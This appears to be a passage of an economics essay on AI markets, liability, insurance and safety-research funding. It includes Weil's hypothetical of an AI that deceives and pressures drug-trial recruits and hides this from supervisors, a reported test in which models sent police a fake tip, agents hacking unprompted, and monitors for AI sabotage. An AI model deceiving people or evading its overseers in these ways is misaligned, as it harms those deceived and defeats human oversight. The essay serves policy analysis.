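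Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. One, from Maresca's second model, is that investors may expect AI to enrich shareholders and leave the people who price bonds worse off. Another is that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, although the cost of insuring against an American default showed no strong pattern around the releases. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2025) develops a third, that AI will shift income to wealthy people, who save more of it. The data aren't enough to tell which is right. Andrews and Farboodi give good reason to think that bond investors take AI seriously, but their study doesn't show whether those investors expect it to be good or bad for most people.

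One related result concerns the direction of AI research. Building on the first draft, Daniel Björkegren found that bond yields fell around releases of closed models, whose developers keep the trained system to themselves, and rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. Bond prices may therefore respond differently to different kinds of AI, but the same ambiguity applies to what the difference means.

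### When an overvaluation leaves something behind

In Caballero's model, a wrong price can change the future that investors were trying to forecast. AI equipment does work that people used to do, which shifts income to the owners of capital. As they get richer, they save more, so interest rates fall and a larger stock of equipment becomes worthwhile. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of capital, with a threshold between them.

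Rational investors who start at the low level stay there, because the prices that would justify a lot of building make sense only once a lot of capital already exists. But suppose investors wrongly believe that AI capital will earn an extra 4 per cent a year. They bid up its price, and firms build more because what they build is now worth more than it costs. When the extra returns fail to appear, investors gradually lower their expectations. In the model, the extra return they expect after t years is 4/(1 + ht) per cent, where h measures how quickly they learn at the start. If h is 0.1, they still expect an extra 2 per cent after ten years. If h is 1, they expect 2 per cent after one year and 0.4 per cent after nine.

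The outcome depends on whether enough capital is in place before investors' optimism becomes too weak. Once AI equipment is in use, each addition reduces the optimism needed to keep building, and beyond a threshold none is needed. Past that point, share prices can fall back to a rational level and the capital stock stays high, because owners find it worthwhile to replace data centres as they wear out. If investors learn the truth too soon, prices crash, owners let the equipment run down, and the economy returns to where it began.

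Caballero quotes Keynes's 1931 view that the building of 1925 to 1929 greatly enriched the world, even though some of it was ill-judged. Caballero's figures are illustrative, so his model shows that a boom can have a lasting effect but doesn't estimate how likely the AI boom is to have one. In the model, wages never fall below their starting level, even after a crash, because he assumes that AI equipment arrives together with more of the ordinary equipment people work with.

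The model has only one kind of AI, so strictly it describes how much AI the economy ends up with rather than which kind. But it resembles the case of strong path dependence in Acemoglu's model, where a temporary profit advantage can permanently decide which technology wins. If investors overvalue one approach to AI for long enough, its lead in equipment, software and trained people could remain after they correct their mistake. This could happen without anyone choosing that direction. Nothing in the mechanism makes the direction a good one, and it would work the same way for a technology that harmed people outside the market.

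### Do the alternatives do better?

Defenders of markets can accept these limits and reply that prices are still more accurate than the alternatives. Traders lose money when they misjudge the future, but an official who makes the same mistake may well keep his job. Future people can't bid in markets, but they can't vote either. Experts disagree widely about AI. In one survey that Chow and colleagues cite, the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050 and the median economist expected it after 2070.

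This reply is persuasive about assets like Miller's roof, whose faults somebody will eventually pay for. It is much less persuasive about harms that no owner will pay for, because better forecasting does not put them into the price. A legislature can at least consider the people harmed, but Miller doubts that it will act well when the harm is global and delayed, people disagree about whether it exists, and politicians don't understand how it would happen. He writes that he once loved markets but now thinks they are probably steering humanity towards an AI that nobody can control.

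Researchers could test part of the dispute by checking whether the growth rates implied by long-term real interest rates were more accurate than the forecasts that government agencies and professional economists made on the same dates. Chow and colleagues assembled bond yields and survey forecasts from dozens of countries, but used them to show that interest rates rise with expected growth. Even a direct comparison would have few independent cases, because Britain's inflation-linked yields go back only to 1985 and America's to 1999.

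For sudden disasters, one could check whether prices moved before officials did. In 2020 the S&P 500 reached a record high on 19 February before falling. That was three weeks after the World Health Organization declared the new coronavirus an international emergency and three weeks before it called the outbreak a pandemic. Investors therefore reacted after the first announcement but before the second, and it would take many such episodes to establish whether they are typically slow or quick.

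The most relevant test would check whether the relative share prices of firms working on rival technologies predicted which technology later did more good. This would require waiting several decades and measuring benefit by something other than profit, such as the years of healthy life that Acemoglu used to compare medical technologies.

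## Liability as a price on harm

Liability law can give a technology's developer a reason to prefer designs that injure fewer people. If the people a technology injures can sue, the developer has to count their expected losses among its own costs. Similarly, a house buyer deducts the cost of fixing a failing roof from her offer because she will have to pay for it.

The American law professor Gabriel Weil wants tort law, the law of civil claims for injury, to be the main way of governing the most capable AI models. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) contrasts these models with carbon emissions. Officials can estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide and tax it, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. He thinks it is hard to estimate in advance how much risk an AI laboratory's decision adds, but that victims will often be able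 to trace an injury to one system and the companies behind it.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability requires the firm to pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. The American judge Learned Hand defined reasonable care in economic terms in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Under his test, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm.

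Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, has a 5 per cent chance of causing a $100 million accident. Extra testing would cost $2 million and reduce the chance to 2 per cent, which prevents $3 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, a firm that skips the tests expects to pay $5 million in damages, while a firm that runs them expects to pay $2 million for the tests and $2 million in damages. Under negligence, the tests free the firm from liability, so it pays $2 million instead of $5 million. Either rule gets the firm to run the tests, provided the court judges reasonable care correctly.

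Victims bear the remaining $2 million of expected harm under negligence, and the firm bears it under strict liability. This can change what the firm develops. Suppose it can build either a general agent that earns $10 million or a narrower tool that earns $7 million. Even with every reasonable precaution, the agent causes $6 million of expected harm and the tool causes $1 million. Under negligence, a careful firm keeps all its earnings, so it builds the agent. Under strict liability, the agent is worth $4 million to the firm and the tool is worth $6 million, so it builds the tool.

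In principle a court could find it negligent to build the agent at all, but American courts don't treat staying out of a business as a reasonable precaution. The economist Steven Shavell argued more generally in 1980 that negligence affects how carefully people do something, while strict liability also affects how much of it they do.

Weil adds that negligence law requires developers only to follow established safety practices, so a firm gains little by discovering new ones. Under strict liability, a firm pays for every injury its system causes, so it gains from any discovery that prevents some of them. He also thinks strict liability is easier for courts, because they wouldn't have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field. They would still have to decide whether the system caused the injury.

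A common worry is that strict liability would discourage useful AI, because developers would pay for the harm they cause outsiders but wouldn't be paid for the benefits outsiders receive. This worry is sound if those benefits are large. Weil proposes subsidising the beneficial work directly, because exempting every developer from damages would reward dangerous projects as well as useful ones.

### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

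A firm is judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages it owes, so harm beyond its assets does not affect its choices. Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. A developer worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $0.5 billion. The other $9.5 billion of expected loss falls on the victims, however strict the law is.

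Suppose a precaution costing $1 billion would halve the chance of the disaster. It would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the firm only $0.25 billion in expected damages, so the firm wouldn't take it. The firm has even less reason to make a disaster smaller. Research that reduced the worst outcome from $1 trillion to $100 billion would prevent $9 billion of expected harm and save the firm nothing, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

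Negligence does slightly better than strict liability here. If the same precaution cost $0.4 billion, a strictly liable firm would still refuse it, since its expected damages would fall by only $0.25 billion. Under negligence, the precaution would free the firm from liability and save it the full $0.5 billion. But the firm would not spend more than $0.5 billion under either rule.

A developer's stock market value also overstates what victims could collect. Much of that value reflects expected future profits, which would probably disappear if the developer's product caused a disaster.

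### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes to collect the missing money in court cases over smaller accidents. If a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victims' losses, to cover the risk of that catastrophe.

His example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its human supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive an equal share of that expected loss, $20 million, in punitive damages.

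The calculation leaves out the probability that the small accident happens during the trial. If the developer puts that probability at 10 per cent when it decides whether to deploy the system, it expects to pay only $200 million in punitive damages, a tenth of the $2 billion risk it is creating. To make the developer bear the full $2 billion, the court would have to divide that amount by the probability of the accident and award $20 billion.

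The same correction only partly works for the $50 billion firm. Dividing its missing $9.5 billion by a 10 per cent chance of a related small accident gives an award of $95 billion, which the firm can't pay either. The most it could lose in the small accident is $50 billion, which adds $5 billion to its expected costs and leaves almost half of the expected harm unpriced. The firm could pay the full award for a single small accident only if that accident had at least a 19 per cent chance of happening. The remedy works better when many small accidents are likely, because each award can then be smaller. Weil accepts that it would fail if developers thought such accidents unlikely.

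He therefore also wants legislatures to make developers carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy its system only if it persuaded an insurer to sell it a policy or its investors to put up the money instead. In the example, an insurer would charge at least $9.5 billion to cover the $95 billion award. The developer would pay this before anything went wrong, and would have to convince someone more cautious than itself.

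One obstacle is that some states, including California and New York, don't allow firms to insure against punitive damages, so legislation would have to change that. The other is the enormous amount involved. For comparison, Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, put insured losses from all the world's natural catastrophes in 2024 at $137 billion.

### Due process, juries and hidden warnings

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims of an AI accident could seldom prove. But Weil argues that punitive damages are meant to deter harm that ordinary damages deter too little, and that ordinary damages can fall short even without malice. Legislatures or state courts could drop the requirement.

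The constitutional limit is harder to remove than the malice rule, because a statute can't override the Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that due process would allow few punitive awards of ten or more times the victims' losses. The award in Weil's drug trial is 200 times the losses. He notes that some precedents support high multiples. *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) fits his purpose fairly well, since the court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in 2007 the court ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and nearly everyone in Weil's imagined catastrophe is outside it.

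Juries would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If the jury in the drug case settled on 0.02 per cent instead of 0.2, the punitive award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some such estimate, and that a jury makes its estimate after a real failure, with more evidence than a regulator has beforehand. That is a good answer to anyone who prefers regulation as a way to avoid guessing. But a regulator can compare many systems and revise its figure, whereas separate juries could each charge a developer for the same flaw, so that five awards of $2 billion would make it pay for one risk five times.

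The proposal could also reward a developer for preventing or hiding the warnings without reducing the danger. Suppose a cheap filter stops the small accidents in the earlier example but does nothing about the 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The filter would save the firm up to $5 billion in expected damages by removing a 10 per cent chance of a ruinous award, but society would lose its warning. Weil acknowledges that the cheapest ways to prevent small harms may not reduce the large risk, although he sees no strong reason to expect this. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the small accident also make the catastrophe less likely, so courts would also have to estimate how much those precautions reduce the risk of catastrophe.

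Some warning signs also leave nobody with a claim worth bringing. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). An incident like this might reveal a lot about a system but do little damage that anyone could sue over. Weil's remedy depends on a lawsuit, so a rule requiring developers to report incidents would have to cover such cases.

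Liability also can't cover some of the ways one developer affects the direction of the whole industry. In another of Weil's examples, Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI responds to the competition by taking less care. If OpenAI's next system then hurts someone, no court would plausibly hold Meta responsible.

### The nuclear precedent

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws a different lesson from nuclear power. It proposes that frontier AI developers should have limited, strict and exclusive liability for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, and a duty to insure against it. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove fault. Exclusive liability means they can sue only the developer, so its suppliers and customers don't each need insurance for the same disaster. The limit caps insurers' losses,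 and few would sell a policy without it.

Trout thinks compulsory insurance would also help with a winner's curse. If five laboratories each estimate the danger of a new system, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to go ahead, and that estimate is probably too low. An insurer's estimate would provide a check on it. Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor developers, advise them on preventing losses and lobby for stricter regulation.

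American nuclear insurance began with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each plant now carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Every owner therefore has a financial reason to want the others to run their plants safely. Insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, well within the limit.

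Japan, by contrast, set no limit on a nuclear operator's liability. The owner of the Fukushima plant had to hold only 120 billion yen of cover, and compensation after the 2011 disaster came to more than 10 trillion yen. The company was liable for the full amount but could not pay it, so the state supplied the money and took control of the company.

Weil rejects Price-Anderson as a model for AI because it leaves the public to bear losses above the limit. If a cap of $16 billion applied to the system with a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, the developer's expected cost would be $160 million, even less than the $0.5 billion without a cap. Weil thinks a cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims. He also points out that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe.

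The two proposals have different purposes. Weil wants a price that reflects the whole risk, but it is doubtful that anyone could collect it. Trout settles for a price that is much too low and relies on insurers to make up for it by supervising developers. Nuclear insurers can inspect a plant against decades of operating records, which AI insurers don't have. Trout presents his scheme as an aid to regulation and not a substitute for it, and on these figures that is the most it could be. (A government could also insure the losses above the limit and spend the premiums on safety research.)

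Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar at New York University, argued in 2026 that strict enterprise liability, which makes a business pay for the injuries its activities cause regardless of fault, could leave victims worse off. This could happen if insurers withdrew coverage. For example, a developer might have $200 million of its own and a $1 billion policy that covers negligence. If the law imposed strict liability and the insurer withdrew, victims of an accident caused by the developer's carelessness could collect at most $200 million, instead of as much as $1.2 billion.

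### What insurers will cover

Insurers have already begun to withdraw from some AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general business liability policies that exclude injuries and damage arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, had drafted broader clauses, which exclude claims connected with any use of AI, for policies that protect company directors and professional firms. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, warned in September that insurers' withdrawal could make businesses slower to adopt AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to build an AI insurance market that would speed up adoption.

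Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured businesses against poor performance by AI models since 2018, and specialist firms have begun selling policies for losses caused by an AI system's mistakes. These policies mostly cover ordinary commercial losses. The cover available to developers themselves is small compared with the risks in Weil's examples. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower.

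Insurers' main fear is that one flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. Most of a car insurer's customers won't crash on the same day, but businesses that use the same model could all suffer from the same mistake.

An insurance exclusion applies equally to a harmless chatbot and a reckless agent, so a developer can't learn from it how dangerous its system is. Insurance begins to influence the direction of technology when premiums differ between designs. If the law made insurance compulsory and insurers generally refused to sell it, they, rather than a legislature, would in effect be banning deployment.

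### The polymer suppliers

Firms have changed their research when liability increased, though not always in a useful way. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied one case in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). In the 1980s an American company called Vitek sold jaw implants that contained Teflon made by DuPont. The implants broke up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Since Vitek could not pay, its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won nearly all of the cases, but only after years of expensive litigation. Makers of silicone breast implants faced mass lawsuits in the same period. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

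Galasso and Luo compared American patents on implants with patents on other medical devices, before and after the lawsuits began. Anything that affected all medical devices, such as a change in hospital budgets, would appear in both groups and cancel out. They found that patenting on implants fell by about 35 per cent relative to the other devices. Patenting on the polymers did not change significantly, which makes sense because implants were a tiny part of the polymer market.

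Liability therefore changed the direction of innovation, at least in that implants ended up with a smaller share of medical device patents. Nobody had set out to move research away from implants, so this was not steering. The liability was also poorly targeted, because a polymer supplier could not redesign a jaw implant and its only precaution was to stop selling. When suppliers did so, the makers of pacemakers and heart valves lost materials too, although their products had not caused the lawsuits. In 1998 Congress protected most suppliers of implant materials from suits of this kind.

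Two other studies by Galasso and Luo suggest that liability and fear of harm can also encourage innovation. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) found that when American states limited the damages doctors could owe, patenting on medical devices fell, particularly in fields where patients sue often. Doctors who worry about lawsuits are presumably more likely to buy devices that prevent mistakes. The other study found that inventors developed more technology for reducing radiation doses after news in 2009 that hospital scanners had exposed patients to too much radiation. Public alarm prompted this response, rather than a change in liability law, but a well-designed liability rule should have a similar effect because scanner makers could make their machines safer.

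Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore reported in 1993 that American manufacturers did more research as their liability costs rose from low to moderate levels, but less when those costs were very high.

For AI, this suggests that liability should fall on whoever can change the design. A hospital that rents a model can choose how to use it but can't retrain it. If the hospital bears all the liability, it may give up on AI, as DuPont gave up on implants. But a developer can't foresee every use, and a rule that made the developer pay for all of a customer's recklessness would give the customer little reason to be careful.

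### American and European law in December 2026

American law does not yet settle who pays when AI causes harm. The Trump administration says it prefers liability to new safety rules, and Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks believe existing liability law would work better. But courts have few precedents on how careful AI developers must be, or on how to divide responsibility between the company that trained an agent and the customer who instructed it. The main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent breaks into a computer without being told to.

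Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more hopeful about civil claims at a Senate hearing on 30 September. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) quotes him praising the common law as flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations. He still urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. Common law also develops slowly, through cases that victims bring after they are hurt, but developers need to know the rule when they choose what to build. Weil therefore wants legislation, because developers change their plans in response to the liability they expect.

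The hearing's chairman, Republican senator Josh Hawley, and Democratic senator Chris Murphy had announced a bill the day before. They had introduced it by 1 October, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes its terms. The bill would amend the federal hacking law so that developers and operators of AI agents could face civil and criminal liability. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. The test for developers would be close to negligence.

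House Democrat Lori Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would also make developers liable to third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). It would create a new federal regulator that could block dangerous models, and it would leave stronger state laws in place.

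Older proposals take different approaches. The AI LEAD Act would extend ordinary product liability to AI systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. A discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act would impose a duty of care on developers and the businesses that deploy their systems, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has published a model bill for legislatures to adopt. It applies only to the few companies that train or control the most advanced models, and exempts start-ups, universities and users.

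None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. The table lists the main thing someone suing a developer would have to show under each.

| Proposal | Stage | What makes the developer liable |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, 2025 | A defective design, a missing warning, a broken warranty or an unreasonably dangerous product |
| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft, March 2026 | A breach of the duty of care, with some claims under strict liability |
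| Future of Life Institute model bill | Model text, July 2026 | Catastrophic harm by its model, with no need to prove a defect |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Senate bill, autumn 2026 | No reasonable safeguards against hacking, when it knew or should have known that the agent could hack |
| CLAIM Act | House draft, October 2026 | Harm by its model, even if it took reasonable care |
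| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December 2026 | An unintended action by its model against a third party |

The CLAIM Act and the model bill come closest to charging developers for the harm that remains after reasonable care, so they have the best chance of influencing which systems developers build. But under strict liability alone, the $50 billion firm in Shavell's problem would still face an expected cost of only $0.5 billion. This difficulty is clearest in the model bill, because developers are least able to pay for catastrophic harm.

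The European Union is further along. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it was not at fault. If technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove, a court can presume the defect once the victim shows it is likely. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects they introduce through later updates. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

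The Directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, and only individuals can claim. If an AI agent shut down a bank, neither the bank nor customers who only lost business while their accounts were frozen could use the Directive to recover their losses. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but abandoned it in 2025.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed that defence. The defence rarely matters for an established product such as a ladder, but it could cover some of the most serious failures of advanced AI. Weil considers the incentive to discover unknown dangers a main advantage of strict liability, and the defence weakens that incentive.

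## Research that markets underfund

A developer that must pay for the harm its system causes has a reason to make that system safer, but much less reason to pay for a discovery that would make every company's systems safer, because most of the benefit would go to others. Economists explained this general problem around 1960, when they were debating who should pay for basic science.

### Five firms and one result

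The economist Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that basic research often proves useful in fields far from the one where it began. A firm that pays for it can't count on using the results, and may struggle to charge others who do. He expected firms with many product lines to do more basic research, since they are more likely to have a use for unexpected results.

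Kenneth Arrow added, in the 1962 paper that Demsetz attacked, that knowledge is hard to sell. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they know it, and once they know it they have no need to pay. Secrecy and patents let an inventor exclude people for a time, so knowledge is only partly a public good. But serving another user costs nothing, so excluding anyone wastes some of the knowledge's value. Arrow concluded that markets would underfund research, basic research most of all.

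Suppose a method for detecting deception by AI models costs 30 to develop and is worth 10 to each of five firms. The total benefit is 50, but no firm will spend 30 to get 10. If all five split the cost equally, each pays 6 and gains 4. A firm that stays out while the other four pay 7.5 each gains the full 10. If two stay out, the remaining three would have to pay 10 each and gain nothing, so the project fails. A contract under which nobody pays unless all five sign would solve this, and it is much easier to arrange among five firms than among five hundred.

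A dominant firm may fund the research without a contract. If the method costs 30 and is worth 50 to the whole industry, a company with 70 per cent of the market gains 35, so it pays the 30 itself and its small rivals benefit for free. AT&T had a near-monopoly of American telephone service when it paid for Bell Labs, where physicists invented the transistor in 1947. But a dominant firm can also overcharge its customers, and it still ignores people outside the market. If the method cost 60 and would spare bystanders 100 of harm, a monopolist that gained the full 50 would still refuse to pay for it.

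### Too little research, or the wrong mix

Underfunding changes the direction of research, as well as the amount, when inventors in some fields collect a smaller share of the value of their work than inventors in others. For example, two projects might each cost 40 and be worth 100 to society. One can be patented and earns its inventor 60, while the other can't be and earns 20, so firms do only the first. A subsidy covering a quarter of all research costs makes the patentable project more profitable but still leaves the other 10 short of breaking even. To get both done at a single subsidy rate, the government would have to cover half the cost of each, even though the patentable project needed no subsidy.

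Markets underfund research most when the inventor can't patent the result, the users can't pay, or the benefits come late. A company that shows an old, unpatented drug works against a new disease has to share the sales with every other maker. Many people get malaria, but few of them have much money. Discounting shrinks the present value of benefits that are decades away. Research on keeping future AI systems under human control can face all three problems at once.

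*Back to Basics* (2021), by Ufuk Akcigit, Douglas Hanley and Nicolas Serrano-Velarde, fits a model to data on French firms and finds that basic research passes on more useful knowledge than applied research. Firms active in more industries spent more on basic research, as Nelson had predicted. In the model, a uniform tax credit can worsen the mix of basic and applied research because it oversubsidises applied work, while spending on public basic research brings larger gains. Acemoglu adds that some fields' ideas matter more for later innovation than others', so a government that funded all basic science at one rate could still support the wrong mix of fields.

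### Who pays for AI safety research

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives best guesses of what philanthropic funders spend on AI safety. The amounts cover training and policy work as well as research, and some money is counted twice because funders also give to one another.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
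| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| All funders in the bulletin | About $550 million | About $1.8 billion |

According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government funding for the field overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up national institutes.

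Companies publish much less about what they spend. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the company's own estimate for one week, 13 to 20 July. R&D World, a trade magazine, puts Anthropic's research and development spending in the first half of 2026 at $9.74 billion. If Anthropic divided its money as it divided its computing power, it spent about $580 million on safety in those six months and $9.2 billion on everything else. This estimate is crude because one week may not be typical and salaries may be divided differently. But it suggests that Anthropic spent about as much on safety in half a year as all the funders in the bulletin gave in a whole year, and nearly 16 times as much on its other research.

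Anthropic presents safety as central to its purpose, so other companies may well spend a smaller share on it. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), which relies almost entirely on public information, reports that DeepSeek and xAI have practically no safety teams. Competition probably keeps the share low. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic writes that it would expect its figures to change if companies coordinated on the pace of development.

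*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares two ways to give safety research more computing power: taking it from customers or taking it from capability research, the work that makes models more powerful. Taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive, whereas taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better models. In Gan's model, shifting customers' computing power to safety early on cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 25 to 14 per cent, or from 75 to 51 per cent if the danger is greater. These results depend on assumed values, and achieving them would require a regulator to decide how much service customers should give up.

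### Safety that customers buy

Customers will pay for some kinds of safety. A bank wants an AI agent that doesn't leak account details or delete records, and it will switch suppliers to get one. But the bank gains almost nothing from a safeguard that stops a stranger from using the same model to design a virus. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups. Those investors expect a return, so most of the money presumably goes into products that customers want.

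Spending on safety can therefore grow without doing much for outsiders, and the figures above don't separate spending that helps outsiders from spending that helps customers. Some research helps both groups. A tool for reading a model's internal activity might help a bank find the cause of an error, and might also reveal that a model is hiding something dangerous.

Outsiders also benefit when somebody keeps working on an unfashionable approach, since it offers an alternative if the dominant one fails. Deep learning was once unfashionable. Researchers had many of its main ideas by the 1980s, but could use them on a large scale only in the 2010s, partly thanks to graphics chips (GPUs) that other people had developed for video games. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2022, first released in 2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos sorted AI papers by topic to see whether companies were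 making research less varied. They found that variety had stopped growing, and that research involving companies was less varied and more influential than academic research. Company researchers specialised in deep learning that needed a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on health and on ethical questions.

That evidence predates ChatGPT, and deep learning has since done far better than its critics expected, so concentrating on it may have been right. The more recent pattern in safety research is mixed. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that money and attention became concentrated on a few names, but that more new organisations started in 2024 than in any earlier year.

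### How much would be enough?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. His baseline assumes that AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it, and that the welfare of future generations has no weight.

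Jones finds that the best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. Across 10 million runs with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent, but it was zero in a third of the runs. According to a Stanford article about the work (Gilson, 2026), Jones recommends spending at least 1 per cent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

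Jones's baseline figure of 15.8 per cent of GDP appears to be much too high on his own assumptions. GDP per head is about $85,000, so spending that share for ten years costs about $134,000 a person, but lowering the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units, because his equation measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in multiples of one year's income. With consistent units, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero. Spending 15.8 per cent would be right if the starting risk were 10 per cent, and a starting risk of 5 per cent would justify about 8 per cent.

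Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Anyone who accepts those figures for the next ten years can defend a very large budget for safety research. By a simpler test, spending 1 per cent of GDP for one year, or about $850 per American, is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's chance of dying by at least 1 in 12,000. Safety research might easily achieve that or might fall far short, and there is no good evidence either way.

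### Prizes and promises to buy

Jones suggests that a tax on GPUs could pay for safety research. Somebody would then have to decide which research to fund. With a prize, the sponsor doesn't have to choose the researchers in advance, because it pays whoever succeeds. In 1714, the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree. Parliament chose the problem and the required accuracy, but left inventors to choose between clocks and astronomy. John Harrison, a clockmaker, built a sea clock that was accurate enough, but spent years arguing with the prize's commissioners about whether he had met the terms.

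An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product once somebody can supply it. The best-known example covers vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and kills many children in poor countries. In 2009 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to it. Manufacturers that promised ten years of supply would receive $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of their doses, and at most $3.50 for the rest.

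Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reviewed the results in 2020. By then companies had developed three vaccines, more than 150 million children had received one, and the vaccines had saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Coverage in the eligible countries caught up with the world average about five years faster than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment.

Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, objected that the price was too high and that much of the subsidy went to Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, which had already developed their vaccines for rich countries. The third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, qualified only in December 2019, with a cheaper product. The commitment probably got factories built and vaccines delivered sooner, but there is little evidence that it led companies to invent the vaccines. The figure of 700,000 lives also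 measures the effect of the vaccines rather than the commitment itself, and donors might have saved many of the same children if they had spent the $1.5 billion on ordinary purchases.

The donors, advised by an expert committee, chose pneumococcus over other diseases, including malaria, and specified what the vaccine had to do. A vaccine trial can measure the result the donors want, which is that fewer children fall ill. For AI safety, writing the specification would be the hardest part. A government could promise to buy a monitor that catches 99 per cent of attempted sabotage by AI agents in a test, but companies would then build monitors for the kinds of sabotage in the test, and a later system might try something else.

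### Insurance fees and matched funding

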